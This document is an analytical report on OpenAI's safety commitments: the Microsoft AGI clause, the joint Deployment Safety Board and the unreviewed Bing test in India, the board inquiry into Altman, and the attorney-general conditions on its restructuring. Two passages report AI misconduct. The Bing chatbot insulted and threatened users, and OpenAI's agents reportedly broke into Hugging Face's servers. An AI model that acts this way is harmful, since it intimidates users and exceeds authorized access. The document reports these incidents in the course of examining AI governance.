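Farrow and Marantz suggest that the promise may already apply. In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", referring to the arrival of superintelligence. This is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its word, because the charter's trigger is the progress of a particular rival and Altman was writing about the field as a whole. But it does show that the charter's example helps little, since two years before AGI, people will probably disagree about whether it is two years away.

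### "Pre-AGI" technologies, 2019

The AGI clause was part of a signed contract, so it had a firmer legal basis. OpenAI needed capital for computing power but did not want to build a product to raise it, because that would have changed its focus. In July 2019 it announced that it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The contract defined AGI almost exactly as the charter did, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

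OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether a system met this definition. Accounts differ somewhat on what would have followed. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" suggests that Microsoft would have kept the older systems and received no rights to AGI itself. The Information describes a broader power to cut off Microsoft's access if the board decided that the AI could outsmart humans. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) likewise describes Microsoft's commercial rights as becoming void. The difference mattered to Microsoft, which went on to build Copilot and other products on OpenAI's models.

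Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019, according to The Information, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. This helps explain how a small laboratory obtained such a strong term from one of the world's largest companies. Microsoft had much more reason to resist the provision once its products depended on OpenAI and AGI seemed less remote.

### The $100 billion threshold, 2023

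In December 2024 journalists reported on a later version of the clause, in an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies. Willison recounts that under this agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. OpenAI put the sum at about $100 billion in documents it gave to investors.

OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and profits above the cap were to go to the nonprofit. The threshold therefore tied AGI to the point at which OpenAI could pay its early investors everything it owed them. If OpenAI's board declared AGI after that, Microsoft would lose access to the technology, but OpenAI would be able to pay it in full. The amount was close to Microsoft's own projection. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo that projected a return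 of $92 billion on a cumulative $13 billion, according to trial testimony reported by GeekWire. The memo does not show how the parties set the threshold, but it suggests that they based the figure on investor returns.

Although the trigger was now a sum of money, an accountant could not simply have checked whether it had been met. The test, as reported, was whether OpenAI's systems had the *ability* to generate $100 billion in profits, which somebody would have had to forecast. Published reports do not say over how many years or at what prices.

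Fortune (2025) reports that until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that observers saw this as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft even after declaring AGI* recounts claims that OpenAI considered doing so by releasing an AI coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. It is unclear how serious this idea was. Such an agent would not outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work, so Microsoft would have had good grounds to contest the declaration. Still, the threat could be useful in negotiations even if OpenAI was not certain to win in court.

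### The expert panel, October 2025

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to change its corporate form, which required Microsoft's consent. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not complete the conversion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. This put Microsoft in a good position to ask for changes to the AGI clause.

Under the agreement OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also obtained rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A declaration could therefore no longer cut Microsoft off from the technology it most wanted.

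The panel's confirmation would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and its position as the exclusive cloud provider for access to OpenAI's models through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses. It would also have ended OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft, although OpenAI would have paid what it already owed over a longer period. Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's research, which were otherwise due to run through 2030. Research meant the confidential methods used to develop models, and OpenAI also counted models intended only for internal use or research. But Microsoft would have kept its rights to model weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models.

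The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticizes the companies for not saying who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition of AGI or timeline for it. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin*.

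The panel was to act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. It could reject a premature declaration, which was Microsoft's worry, but on the announced terms it had no power to rule that OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it. Someone worried about safety would want protection against a late declaration at least as much. OpenAI did have a financial reason to declare AGI, since it paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. A verified declaration would have saved it $2 billion a year on annual sales of $10 billion. But OpenAI might also have wanted to avoid the public alarm and government attention that a declaration would bring.

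The 2025 agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners, although OpenAI had worried in 2018 about a race in the last stage of AGI development. Microsoft could use OpenAI's intellectual property for this work, subject to limits on computing power if it did so before OpenAI declared AGI. The companies set those limits far above what developers used to train the leading models of the day.

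### From "unchanged" to gone in two months

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own arrangement stood (OpenAI, 2026). They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. OpenAI and the panel therefore kept their roles, and a verified declaration would have had the same consequences as in October.

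The Amazon deal nevertheless led to the end of the clause. OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft was concerned that this would violate the contract giving its own cloud, Azure, exclusivity. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes in person (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*). Microsoft had considered legal action. It talked about a dispute but never sued, according to the independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026).

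The new agreement came on April 27, two months after the joint statement. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others and sell its products on any cloud (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue from OpenAI's models.

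OpenAI did not use the term AGI in the announcement. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both infer from the words about technology progress that the clause no longer applies. A person familiar with Microsoft's position confirmed this to the Financial Times, whose report appears in The Irish Times as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," the person said, adding that Microsoft no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. Under the published terms, nobody now has to decide whether a system is AGI, because a declaration would change neither the license nor the payments. OpenAI did not say what would become of the expert panel.

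### Safety condition or commercial term?

The clause originally had a safety purpose. OpenAI's founders did not want one profit-seeking corporation to control AGI, and OpenAI committed in its charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". If Microsoft's rights stopped short of AGI, the nonprofit's board could decide what to do with the technology, including keeping it in the laboratory for years or never releasing it, without owing Microsoft a product.

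But the clause did not require OpenAI to test a system it had declared to be AGI, delay its release or let an outsider examine it. OpenAI could have sold the system the next day to anyone who would pay, including Microsoft on new terms. Declaring AGI would have moved control from Microsoft to OpenAI, which would have made people safer only if OpenAI's board was the better steward.

That board was easier to replace than the contract suggested. In November 2023 it fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Microsoft announced that it would create a new operation for him and any employees who followed, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. The board reinstated Altman within five days, and three of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Farrow and Marantz quote a text in which Altman asked Nadella whether he would accept a particular set of new directors.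 Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft's agreements gave it broad access to OpenAI's technology but not operational control, according to RCPmag's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). That may well describe the contract accurately, but Altman still consulted Microsoft, which stood to lose most from a declaration of AGI, about who would sit on the board that could make one.

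The profit threshold moved the clause further from its original purpose. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might earn too little to trigger the clause, while software that did most of the world's bookkeeping might reach the $100 billion threshold without endangering anyone. In October 2025, Microsoft secured its access to models developed after AGI. After that, the clause mostly determined how long OpenAI had to share its revenue and when Microsoft's exclusivity would end.

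The restriction on research methods is the best remaining argument that the clause still protected the public. Internal models and unpublished techniques may be among the most dangerous things a laboratory has, and a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's obligation to share them with Microsoft. But Microsoft's rights to them would have expired after 2030 anyway, and it would have kept the weights of any model OpenAI had released as a product.

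How the parties used the clause also suggests a commercial purpose. OpenAI reportedly considered declaring AGI early to gain freedom from Microsoft, while Microsoft feared losing access and income. No published account describes either side invoking the clause because a particular system was dangerous. By April 2026, the clause was mainly something OpenAI could trade.

### The case for removing it

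OpenAI and Microsoft had good reasons to drop the clause. A contract worth billions of dollars depended on a term that the two chief executives defined differently, and a declaration might well have led to years of litigation. Judges would have had to rule on whether a system outperformed humans at most economically valuable work, or on whether it could one day earn $100 billion. At least under the earlier versions of the clause, customers could also have suffered if OpenAI had suddenly withdrawn the models that Microsoft's products relied on.

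The clause also gave both companies a reason to be dishonest about their technology. OpenAI could gain by exaggerating its progress, and Microsoft by playing it down. Now that no payments depend on whether a system is AGI, OpenAI's researchers can give their view without affecting what the company owes Microsoft. Candid assessments may be more useful to regulators and the public than a trigger that nobody could apply.

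Microsoft also made a substantial concession by giving up exclusivity. An exclusive license to the most capable AI in the world is itself a concentration of power, and OpenAI can now offer its models through Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI may also be freer to assist a rival, since it no longer has to wait for AGI to license its technology to others. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had set up a process to stop transferring frontier research to Microsoft, except what Microsoft needs for its products. This achieves part of what declaring AGI would have done, without OpenAI having to persuade a panel first.

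These arguments justify removing a bad trigger, but they don't explain why the parties didn't replace it with a better one. The companies could, for instance, have agreed that OpenAI would withhold any model that crossed a specified threshold for biological or cyber capabilities until outside experts had reviewed it. That threshold would also have been hard to measure, as Anthropic's experience shows, but it would have been based on dangerous capabilities. Neither company had a strong commercial reason to ask for it. OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon, Microsoft wanted certainty, and they could agree to both without addressing safety.

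The October 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to use models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not define these guardrails in its announcement or name anyone to judge whether they were appropriate, and it did not mention them in its April 2026 announcement. If the phrase is still in the contract, Microsoft and OpenAI will decide between themselves what it requires. The companies already had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review frontier models before release, and Microsoft had been accused of bypassing it years earlier.

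## The joint safety review board of Microsoft and OpenAI, and the test in India

Unlike the AGI clause, the Deployment Safety Board dealt with existing systems, and it reviewed several of them. But in late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed the model. One of OpenAI's directors heard about the test only because someone mentioned it to her after a meeting.

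### What the board was supposed to do

The fullest official description is in a paper that Microsoft (2023) prepared for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies together defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its "first release or downstream deployment". Teams from the companies documented in detail how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Sometimes they also used outside evaluators. The review covered the model's capabilities, since developers often don't know these when they finish training. Microsoft then separately reviewed any product it built on the model.

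Suppose OpenAI trains a model that crosses a threshold because it writes much better code than the last one. The joint board would examine the model itself, including whether it could help someone break into a computer network. If Microsoft wanted to put the model into Bing, Microsoft's own reviewers would then check whether Bing's filters stopped requests for that kind of help.

On paper, the joint safety review board was a better safety condition than the AGI clause, because a model's capabilities triggered the review and the companies could still change or withhold the model at that point. Microsoft says that it and OpenAI set up the process in 2021, before any regulator required one, and that they had used it for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

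In describing the process, Microsoft leaves out most of what would show how much power the board had. It doesn't name the members, say how many each company appointed, or explain what happened if the two sides disagreed. Both companies evidently took part, but it is unclear whether anyone on the board was independent of them. Microsoft also writes of a duty to "review" models, which is weaker than a duty to obtain approval. A company could submit a model, hear the board's objections and release it anyway without violating a duty to review. But judging by later disputes over what the board had approved, people at OpenAI seem to have thought its clearance was required.

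It is also unclear whether Microsoft was contractually required to use the board. Microsoft mentions no contract when describing it. The companies' 2019 contract predates the board by two years, so a binding term would probably be in a later agreement, and the companies have not published their later agreements in full. Without such a term, the board was a joint policy that either company could disregard without legal consequences.

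Even with a contract, only OpenAI could have enforced it, and it had strong reasons not to. It trained its models on Microsoft's computers and received another $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023. A lawsuit over a small test in a search engine would have put both the computing and the funding at risk.

OpenAI later set out a clearer division of authority over its own releases. In December 2023, it announced an advisory group that would review safety reports and send them to the company's executives and directors. The executives would decide on deployment, and the directors could reverse their decisions, ThePrint reported. But OpenAI's directors had no comparable authority over Microsoft's executives, so the procedure could not have replaced a binding rule between the two companies.

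### The test in India

Farrow and Marantz brought the test to wide attention in their New Yorker profile of Altman. According to a summary by the Indian news site Madhyamam, they reported that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in Bing in India without the joint board's clearance. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about the same incident in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), she said Microsoft had deployed the model before the board evaluated it.

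Signs of a test in India had been public for years. In February 2023, after the new Bing began insulting and threatening some users, people found complaints from India about similar behavior. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, credits the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with pointing them out. The complaints dated from November 2022, when Microsoft was publicly testing the chatbot under the code name Sydney, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* also reported. When an Indian user named Gupta told the chatbot he might share screenshots of their conversation, it called this a "futile and desperate attempt" and told him nobody would believe him, according to Fortune (2023).

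It isn't known which model Gupta was using, so his conversation may not be a harm that the missing review would have prevented. Microsoft said in February 2023 that Sydney was an old code name and that it had been testing a chatbot in India since late 2020 with "earlier models", according to Semafor. GPT-4 did not exist in 2020, so Microsoft may have run older systems in India for two years and added GPT-4 for some users near the end. The complaints therefore show that Microsoft was experimenting on the public, but not that the unreviewed model caused the behavior.

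In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness. One of the organizers, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, told the New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests in India had used the model. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article and that Microsoft denied it, so readers at the time had good reason to discount it. Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 in Bing in India.

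Shaw may have been misinformed. Large search engines run many experiments at once, and a spokesman would have to rely on what engineers told him about a test from eighteen months earlier. But if Microsoft's own press office couldn't establish which model had been used, OpenAI, which had much less access to Bing, would have found it very hard to check whether Microsoft was sending models for review.

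It is also unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam writes that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against it, but also that OpenAI's leadership was not told of it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff. Or the advice may be a confused reference to a warning that OpenAI reportedly gave before Bing's public launch in February 2023. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The published evidence doesn't settle whether he knew. If he did, he withheld something his directors would have wanted to hear, and if he didn't, Microsoft had bypassed the joint board without telling OpenAI's chief executive.

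Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the episode was "kind of completely ignored". No published account describes a penalty for Microsoft or a formal protest from OpenAI.

### Did the missing review matter?

Campbell testified that the model posed no great risk. She worried about the precedent, because she thought the companies needed to follow their safety procedures reliably before models became more dangerous. This modest claim is more credible because she testified for Musk, whose lawyers would have benefited from a more alarming one.

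Microsoft could reply that reviewing every small experiment would slow its engineers for little benefit. Search companies routinely test new features on a small share of users, which can expose problems before a wider launch. The companies might also have disagreed about whether a limited test counted as a release. The wording about "first release or downstream deployment" comes from October 2023, nearly a year after the test, and the rule may have been looser in 2022.

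These are good arguments for writing an exemption into the procedure. For example, the companies could have allowed tests on up to a thousand users who had agreed to take part, if Microsoft told the board beforehand. The arguments are weaker as a defence of what Microsoft did, because when one side exempts itself without telling the other, the other side can't tell a reasonable exception from a breach. And people in India who opened Bing were exposed to the model whether Microsoft called this a test or a release.

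The precedent also matters because skipping a review could do more harm with a later model. With an early GPT-4, the likely result was some false or abusive replies. A later model might give real help to someone planning a cyberattack, and a company that had skipped one review without consequences would have less reason to wait for the next.

### OpenAI's warning before the Bing launch

Microsoft announced the new Bing in February 2023, with a chatbot based on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that Microsoft had gone ahead despite OpenAI's warning about the danger of putting the model into Bing too early (recounted in Dixit, 2023, *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*).

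Within days the chatbot had unsettled several users, including the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns, because the strangest replies came in long exchanges, and later relaxed the limit gradually. Digital Trends concluded that OpenAI's reported warnings "held water".

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He was probably right that testers could not anticipate everything millions of people would type. But Microsoft also had evidence from outside the lab, because users in India had complained of similar conversations the previous November. If a review board had seen those complaints, it could have asked for the five-turn limit before the launch. Even if the complaints concerned an older model, they showed how a chatbot in a search engine could go wrong.

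Microsoft describes its preparation more favorably, saying that experts tested the model and then the Bing application over many rounds before the limited preview, and that it released the product in stages to fix problems as they emerged. It presents the limit on conversation length as one of several ways to manage risk. Microsoft also says that the joint board reviewed GPT-4, though not when, so the launch isn't a second known case of bypassing the board. It does suggest that OpenAI's objections were not binding, or at least that OpenAI did not try to use any power it had to stop the launch.

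Semafor criticized Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian test at first, because transparency is one of the company's own principles for responsible AI. Semafor also acknowledged that Microsoft had long been a leader in AI ethics.

### What the directors were told

OpenAI's directors depended on Altman to tell them what the joint board had decided, and two disputes gave them reason to doubt his reports.

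In December 2022, according to Farrow and Marantz, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel, apparently the joint board, had approved several features planned for GPT-4. The directors discovered the error only because one of them, Helen Toner, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. One of these would have let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning deserves a separate review because it can weaken a model's built-in safeguards. Altman may have misunderstood how far the process had got, or expected approval to follow shortly.

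The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo arose the following year. OpenAI announced the model, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle longer texts, in November 2023. Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the model did not need the board's approval, citing the company's general counsel, Jason Kwon. When Murati asked Kwon, he said he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. Farrow and Marantz quote the exchange, which was part of the material OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, collected for the directors.

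It was unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. The board had already examined GPT-4, and a version that mainly cost less might not have crossed a new capability threshold. But GPT-4 Turbo could also read much longer documents, which let it do things GPT-4 couldn't. On this account, the chief executive of OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, decided that the review requirement didn't apply by citing a legal opinion that the lawyer he attributed it to did not recognize.

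At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer had been asked to assume that Molo's version was true, so his testimony supports the view that the conduct would be serious but adds no evidence that Altman did it.

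In a recorded deposition that the jury saw the same day, McCauley testified from her own experience that OpenAI's structure was meant to withstand pressure from investors but worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed. The directors could not have questioned Microsoft about the Indian test, for example, without knowing that it had taken place. They were also no longer sure they could trust what Altman told them.

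### The inquiry that the departing directors demanded

After the staff sided with Altman in November 2023, the directors who had fired him could bargain only with their own resignations. According to Farrow and Marantz, the departing directors agreed to resign on condition that there would be an independent inquiry into Altman's conduct. This was a safety condition in a deal over control of the company, because the inquiry would let someone outside the dispute establish whether OpenAI's chief executive had misled the people responsible for overseeing him, including about safety reviews.

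The condition had the same weakness as any term that one side must perform after closing. Once Toner and McCauley had resigned, they could no longer vote on who ran the inquiry or demand to see its results. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board as part of the settlement. They oversaw the inquiry and hired the law firm WilmerHale. Altman had discussed the makeup of the new board with Nadella during the negotiations, so the person under investigation had some influence over who would supervise the inquiry. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

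In March 2024, OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had found a breakdown of trust between the former directors and Altman. It said the firm had concluded that the directors acted within their discretion when they fired Altman, but that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI also said the directors' decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Altman stayed as chief executive and rejoined the board.

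OpenAI published only a summary. Farrow and Marantz report that WilmerHale never wrote a full report and instead briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Companies often prefer oral briefings when they expect litigation, since opponents may try to obtain a written report and employees may leak it. Musk had sued OpenAI about a week before the announcement, so an oral briefing may have been a sensible precaution for the company. But it left the former directors, the staff and later board members with no document in which to check how the lawyers had reached their conclusions.

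The review's defenders call it thorough and independent, and there is evidence for this. WilmerHale is a large firm with a reputation to protect. By OpenAI's account, it interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and read more than 30,000 documents. It also did not fully vindicate Altman, because it accepted that the directors had been entitled to fire him. Taylor and Summers defended the process in The Economist in May 2024, after Toner and McCauley had written there that OpenAI could not be trusted to govern itself. They also had a fair reason to supervise the review themselves, since a company's directors normally oversee an investigation of its chief executive.

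OpenAI's statement about product safety may be accurate and still reveal little about the joint board. McCauley complained about resistance to oversight and unreliable information, and a director can worry about both without believing that any particular product is dangerous. Even if WilmerHale's investigation was thorough, outsiders cannot tell without a written report whether it looked into the Indian test, compared the approvals with what Altman had told the directors, or asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo.

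The departing directors might have protected the condition better by settling its details before they resigned. They could have named the investigators, required a written report, reserved the right to read it, and asked for a date by which OpenAI would publish at least a redacted version. But they had only a few days, and Altman's side might have refused.

### The board since the agreements of 2025 and 2026

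It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists. OpenAI did not mention the board when announcing its new agreements with Microsoft in October 2025 and April 2026, and neither company appears to have said publicly that the board has closed. It may still meet, perhaps under another name. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the process to change over time.

If the board survives, it covers a smaller part of the market than it did. In 2021 Microsoft was OpenAI's main commercial partner, so a review by the two companies could cover almost every important use of a new OpenAI model. OpenAI can now also sell through Amazon and other cloud companies, which had no part in designing the board. A review before OpenAI first releases a model would still protect customers on every cloud, but a review done only before Microsoft adds the model to its own products would not.

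Microsoft may see little need for a joint process because it already runs its own safety review for each product. OpenAI may not want a competitor to have a say in when it can release a model. Both companies could therefore let the board lapse without either having a reason to complain.

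## OpenAI's restructuring: conditions set by two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI accept safety terms. Unlike Microsoft, which negotiated for commercial rights in the same restructuring, the attorneys general represented the public and don't need OpenAI's models or revenue. A business partner might accept either in exchange for dropping a term.

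The conditions were seriously tested nine months later, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack.

### Why the two states had a say

The OpenAI nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities because the people a charity serves are usually too many and too scattered to sue. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general is mainly responsible for protecting charitable assets in that state, including those of nonprofits from other states.

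In October 2024, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's restructuring plan, which originally would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) responded to a critics' petition by assuring Bonta that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to do so. Also in 2025, after prompting from both offices, OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control.

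The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, through special voting shares called Class N. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it also owned about 26 percent of the equity at closing, a stake worth roughly $130 billion and slightly smaller than Microsoft's.

Like DeepMind's founders in 2014, the attorneys general had leverage before the deal closed. They could have tried to block it in court, and some of OpenAI's funding depended on closing by the end of the year. California also wanted to keep OpenAI in the state. The first term of its agreement keeps the company's headquarters there, and the preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue. A state that wants to keep a large employer may hesitate to confront it, though California did confront OpenAI a year later.

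### What OpenAI agreed to

The most detailed public text is a six-page memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), dated October 27, 2025. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection with similar conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), the group campaigning over the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in all. These are the main ones that bear on safety:

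| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Deadline or notice |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, as long as it holds the Class N shares | 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights |
| Duty on safety and security | The company's directors may consider only the mission, and no financial or other interest | In force from the restructuring |
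| Safety and Security Committee | It remains a committee of the Foundation and gets, by contract, "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security | OpenAI sends the contract and any material amendment to California promptly |
| Stopping a release | The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority |
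| Overlapping directors | The committee's chair and at least one other director sit only on the Foundation's board | Second director within one year |
| Information for the chair | The chair may observe all meetings of the company's board and receives what its directors receive | Continuous |
| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission | At least once a year |
| Meetings with California | Foundation directors and senior company staff make themselves available to the attorney general's office | Twice a year for the directors, quarterly for the staff |

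### The duty to consider only the mission

Not For Private Gain considers the second of these terms the most important. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against a public purpose, but on safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If tests suggest that a new model could help someone shut down a hospital's computers, and fixing this would take three months, the directors may not count the lost sales as a reason to release the model now. They may still consider profit when they set the model's price.

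At least at first, the directors decide which questions are about safety. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it distinguishes these from other questions. OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon, for instance, brings in revenue but also raises questions about how the armed forces will use the model. It isn't publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the contract.

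A breach would also be hard to prove. The rule restricts the directors' reasons, and directors who want an early release can usually find a reason that refers to the mission. They can argue that people benefit from having better models sooner, or that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful competitors to influence how AGI turns out. Some directors will sincerely believe this. An outsider would need board minutes or testimony to show that the directors had decided for financial reasons.

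Neither the Foundation nor the company mentions safety in its mission, so Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, expects that "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it" (Fortune, 2026). The memorandum partly addresses this objection by naming safety and security separately. But the directors still have to use a sentence about benefiting humanity to work out how much risk is acceptable.

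### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first four members, so he helped review his own company's safety decisions. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later and now chairs it. In September 2024 the board gave the committee authority to oversee safety practices across OpenAI, in a resolution that OpenAI has not published.

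Under the 2025 conditions, the committee has clearer powers than the joint safety board with Microsoft had. It can stop a model that passes every threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI therefore can't get around the committee by loosening the thresholds. The committee also acts on its own judgment of the risk, whereas the AGI clause required agreement on a definition first.

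The committee's power over work inside the company is less certain. The memorandum allows the committee to require measures "up to and including" halting a release, and the company's lawyers might argue that stopping a training run exceeds that limit. The Foundation's lawyers could reply that the committee oversees development as well as deployment and has an approval right over both. The contract that creates the approval right may settle the question. OpenAI had to give the contract to Bonta but has not made it public.

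The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on other occasions the committee's requests for more data had held up a release and nobody had resisted. No comparable evidence exists for DeepMind's ethics board. Not For Private Gain notes, however, that the public doesn't know when or why OpenAI's committee used its powers. The lack of resistance may mean that OpenAI's executives accept the committee's authority, or that it has only asked for delays that mattered little to the company.

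The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Under the conditions, the company must provide the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The Foundation could therefore ask for a team of engineers to examine models for the committee. But the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, seems to see its role differently. He testified that it is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

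### Who can enforce the terms, and who can change them

Bonta's office signed the memorandum on behalf of the people of California, so the public has a representative who can enforce its terms. The public had no such representative in Google's purchase of DeepMind or in Microsoft's investment. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum applies only to its two parties, so an employee who sees a breach probably can't sue under it, but can report the breach to the attorney general. Both attorneys general are elected, so a successor may give OpenAI less attention.

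The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Bonta could ask a court to order OpenAI to comply. He could also argue that his consent no longer stands if OpenAI misinformed him, since he relied on OpenAI's statements when he gave it and reserved all his rights. But a judge would probably hesitate to undo the restructuring now, because OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026 from investors who relied on the new structure.

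Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, so OpenAI needs a public official's agreement to get out of its terms. Microsoft and OpenAI, by comparison, could drop the AGI clause between themselves.

Some terms still depend on decisions that OpenAI can make alone. The Foundation's control lasts only while it holds the Class N shares, and its board may choose to give them up. If doing so amounts to a change of control, the attorney general gets 21 days' notice. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court, but he cannot veto the change. The Foundation can also change the committee's authority after giving notice, although OpenAI promises elsewhere in the memorandum that the committee will keep the power to halt releases.

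The charter raises a similar problem: OpenAI Group must publish it "as published" on OpenAI's website, and it is unclear whether OpenAI must keep the 2018 text or may amend it. The charter was still online in early September 2026, including the promise to assist a rival.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's directors are supposed to oversee the company's directors, but in June 2026 seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. They also know the business well. But if they approve a risky release as company directors, they are unlikely to use the Foundation's power to dismiss themselves from the company's board.

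In July OpenAI added two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the Foundation's ten directors then had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. OpenAI agreed that a majority of the company's directors would be independent, but the company's board decides which outside interests compromise independence.

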